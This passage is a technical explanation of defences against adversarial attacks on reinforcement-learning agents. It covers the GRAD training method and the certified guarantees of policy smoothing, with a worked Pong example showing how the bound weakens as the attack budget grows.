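1. lets every agent play against every attacker and records the results;
2. calculates a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers that are in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by switching to another member of its collection;
3. trains a new agent against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of agents;
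4. adds both to the collections.

An agent trained by ATLA faces only the latest attacker and may forget how to deal with earlier ones. GRAD keeps earlier attackers in a collection, so the agent may face them again.

The victims were five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each defence, the team selected the agent with median robustness from ten training runs and trained new attackers against it. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average performance was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. One alternative had also been trained against coupled attacks, so such training does not by itself explain GRAD's advantage.

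Longer training might explain part of GRAD's advantage over the ATLA agents. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on three robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 to 10 million. The proof that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium also requires a fixed number of discrete actions, so it doesn't cover these robots, whose actions are continuous.

Liang and colleagues also tested attackers who could change the agent's actions. On Humanoid, GRAD outperformed the other defences by 17% under ordinary action attacks and by 40% under coupled ones. In another test, they limited each perturbation's distance from the average of the last ten, and GRAD was again more robust than the alternatives. They left agents that act on images to future work. The results therefore provide little evidence about how GRAD would protect an Atari agent from an attack such as He and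 colleagues' AAT, whose perturbations also depend on earlier ones.

### Why classifier certificates do not carry over

Training can weaken known attacks but does not rule out a better one. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. For classifiers, defenders often obtain one through randomised smoothing. They run the classifier on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and take the label it chooses most often. An attacker can shift the centre of the noisy copies but not change their spread, which limits how much the probability of each label can change.

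The classifier proof requires that an attack only shift the bell-shaped distribution of the noisy inputs, without changing its shape. An attacker who reacts to the agent's behaviour breaks this condition. Suppose a Pong agent adds noise to two successive observations. The attacker leaves the first one alone and watches the agent's move, which depends partly on the noise. It then perturbs the second observation only if the agent moved up. Whether the second observation is shifted now depends on the noise in the first, so the two together no longer follow a shifted bell curve and the proof does not apply.

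Certifying every action separately avoids this problem, as in Zhang and colleagues' earlier guarantee for Pong. But if even one action could change, the guarantee on the return becomes useless or impractical to compute.

### The guarantee of policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for the total reward that allows individual actions to change. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every new observation, during training and afterwards. The attacker may know the true state and everything that has happened so far, but its perturbations over the whole episode must satisfy

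$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le\; B.$$

It can divide this budget between steps however it likes. If the agent reaches a certain total reward with probability at least $p$ when there is no attack, then under any such attack it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

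The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. It then shows that, in the worst possible game, an optimal attack uses the whole budget on one number in the first observation. This attack doesn't depend on later events, so the distribution is again a shifted bell curve and the classical argument works. The formula is the same as for a classifier, but $B$ now covers an entire episode.

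For example, these are the guaranteed chances of winning a round of Pong:

| $B/\sigma$ | 99% chance without an attack | 90% chance without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 78% |
| 1 | 91% | 61% |
| 2 | 63% | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | 4% |

The guarantee is much more useful against brief attacks than against continuous ones. An FGSM perturbation that changes each pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 0.001 has an L2 norm of 0.084. If the attacker perturbs two images, the combined norm is 0.12, and with $\sigma = 0.2$ an agent that normally wins 99% of rounds is guaranteed at least a 96% chance of winning. If the attacker perturbs 100 images, the combined norm is 0.84 and the guaranteed chance falls to 3%.

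The theorem makes no assumptions about the policy's network and doesn't require the task to be a Markov decision process. It does assume that the attacker alters each image only once, when it first arrives, and that the altered image and its noise then stay unchanged in the agent's stack. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can rewrite stored images.

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually about 100 steps. They estimated each agent's normal performance from 10,000 episodes and used the theorem to calculate a lower bound on its mean reward, which they plotted against $B$. In Pong and Cartpole, the bound for the smoothed agent was higher than the reward an undefended agent actually earned under attack.

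That attack used the victim's Q-values to perturb an observation only when the resulting mistake would lose enough expected reward, so it concentrated its budget on important steps. The team also adapted an attack on smoothed classifiers and tried it on their smoothed agents, which lost much less reward than the guarantee allows. The team could not tell whether the guarantee was too pessimistic or the attack too weak.

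The certificates became much less useful for a full game of Pong. The theorem has to cover games in which the first observation decides everything, but in Pong a player who loses one point can still win the next. A guarantee that used this structure might be stronger, but it would need assumptions about the game that the theorem avoids. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the smoothed policy but uses optimisation to bound the mean total reward directly.
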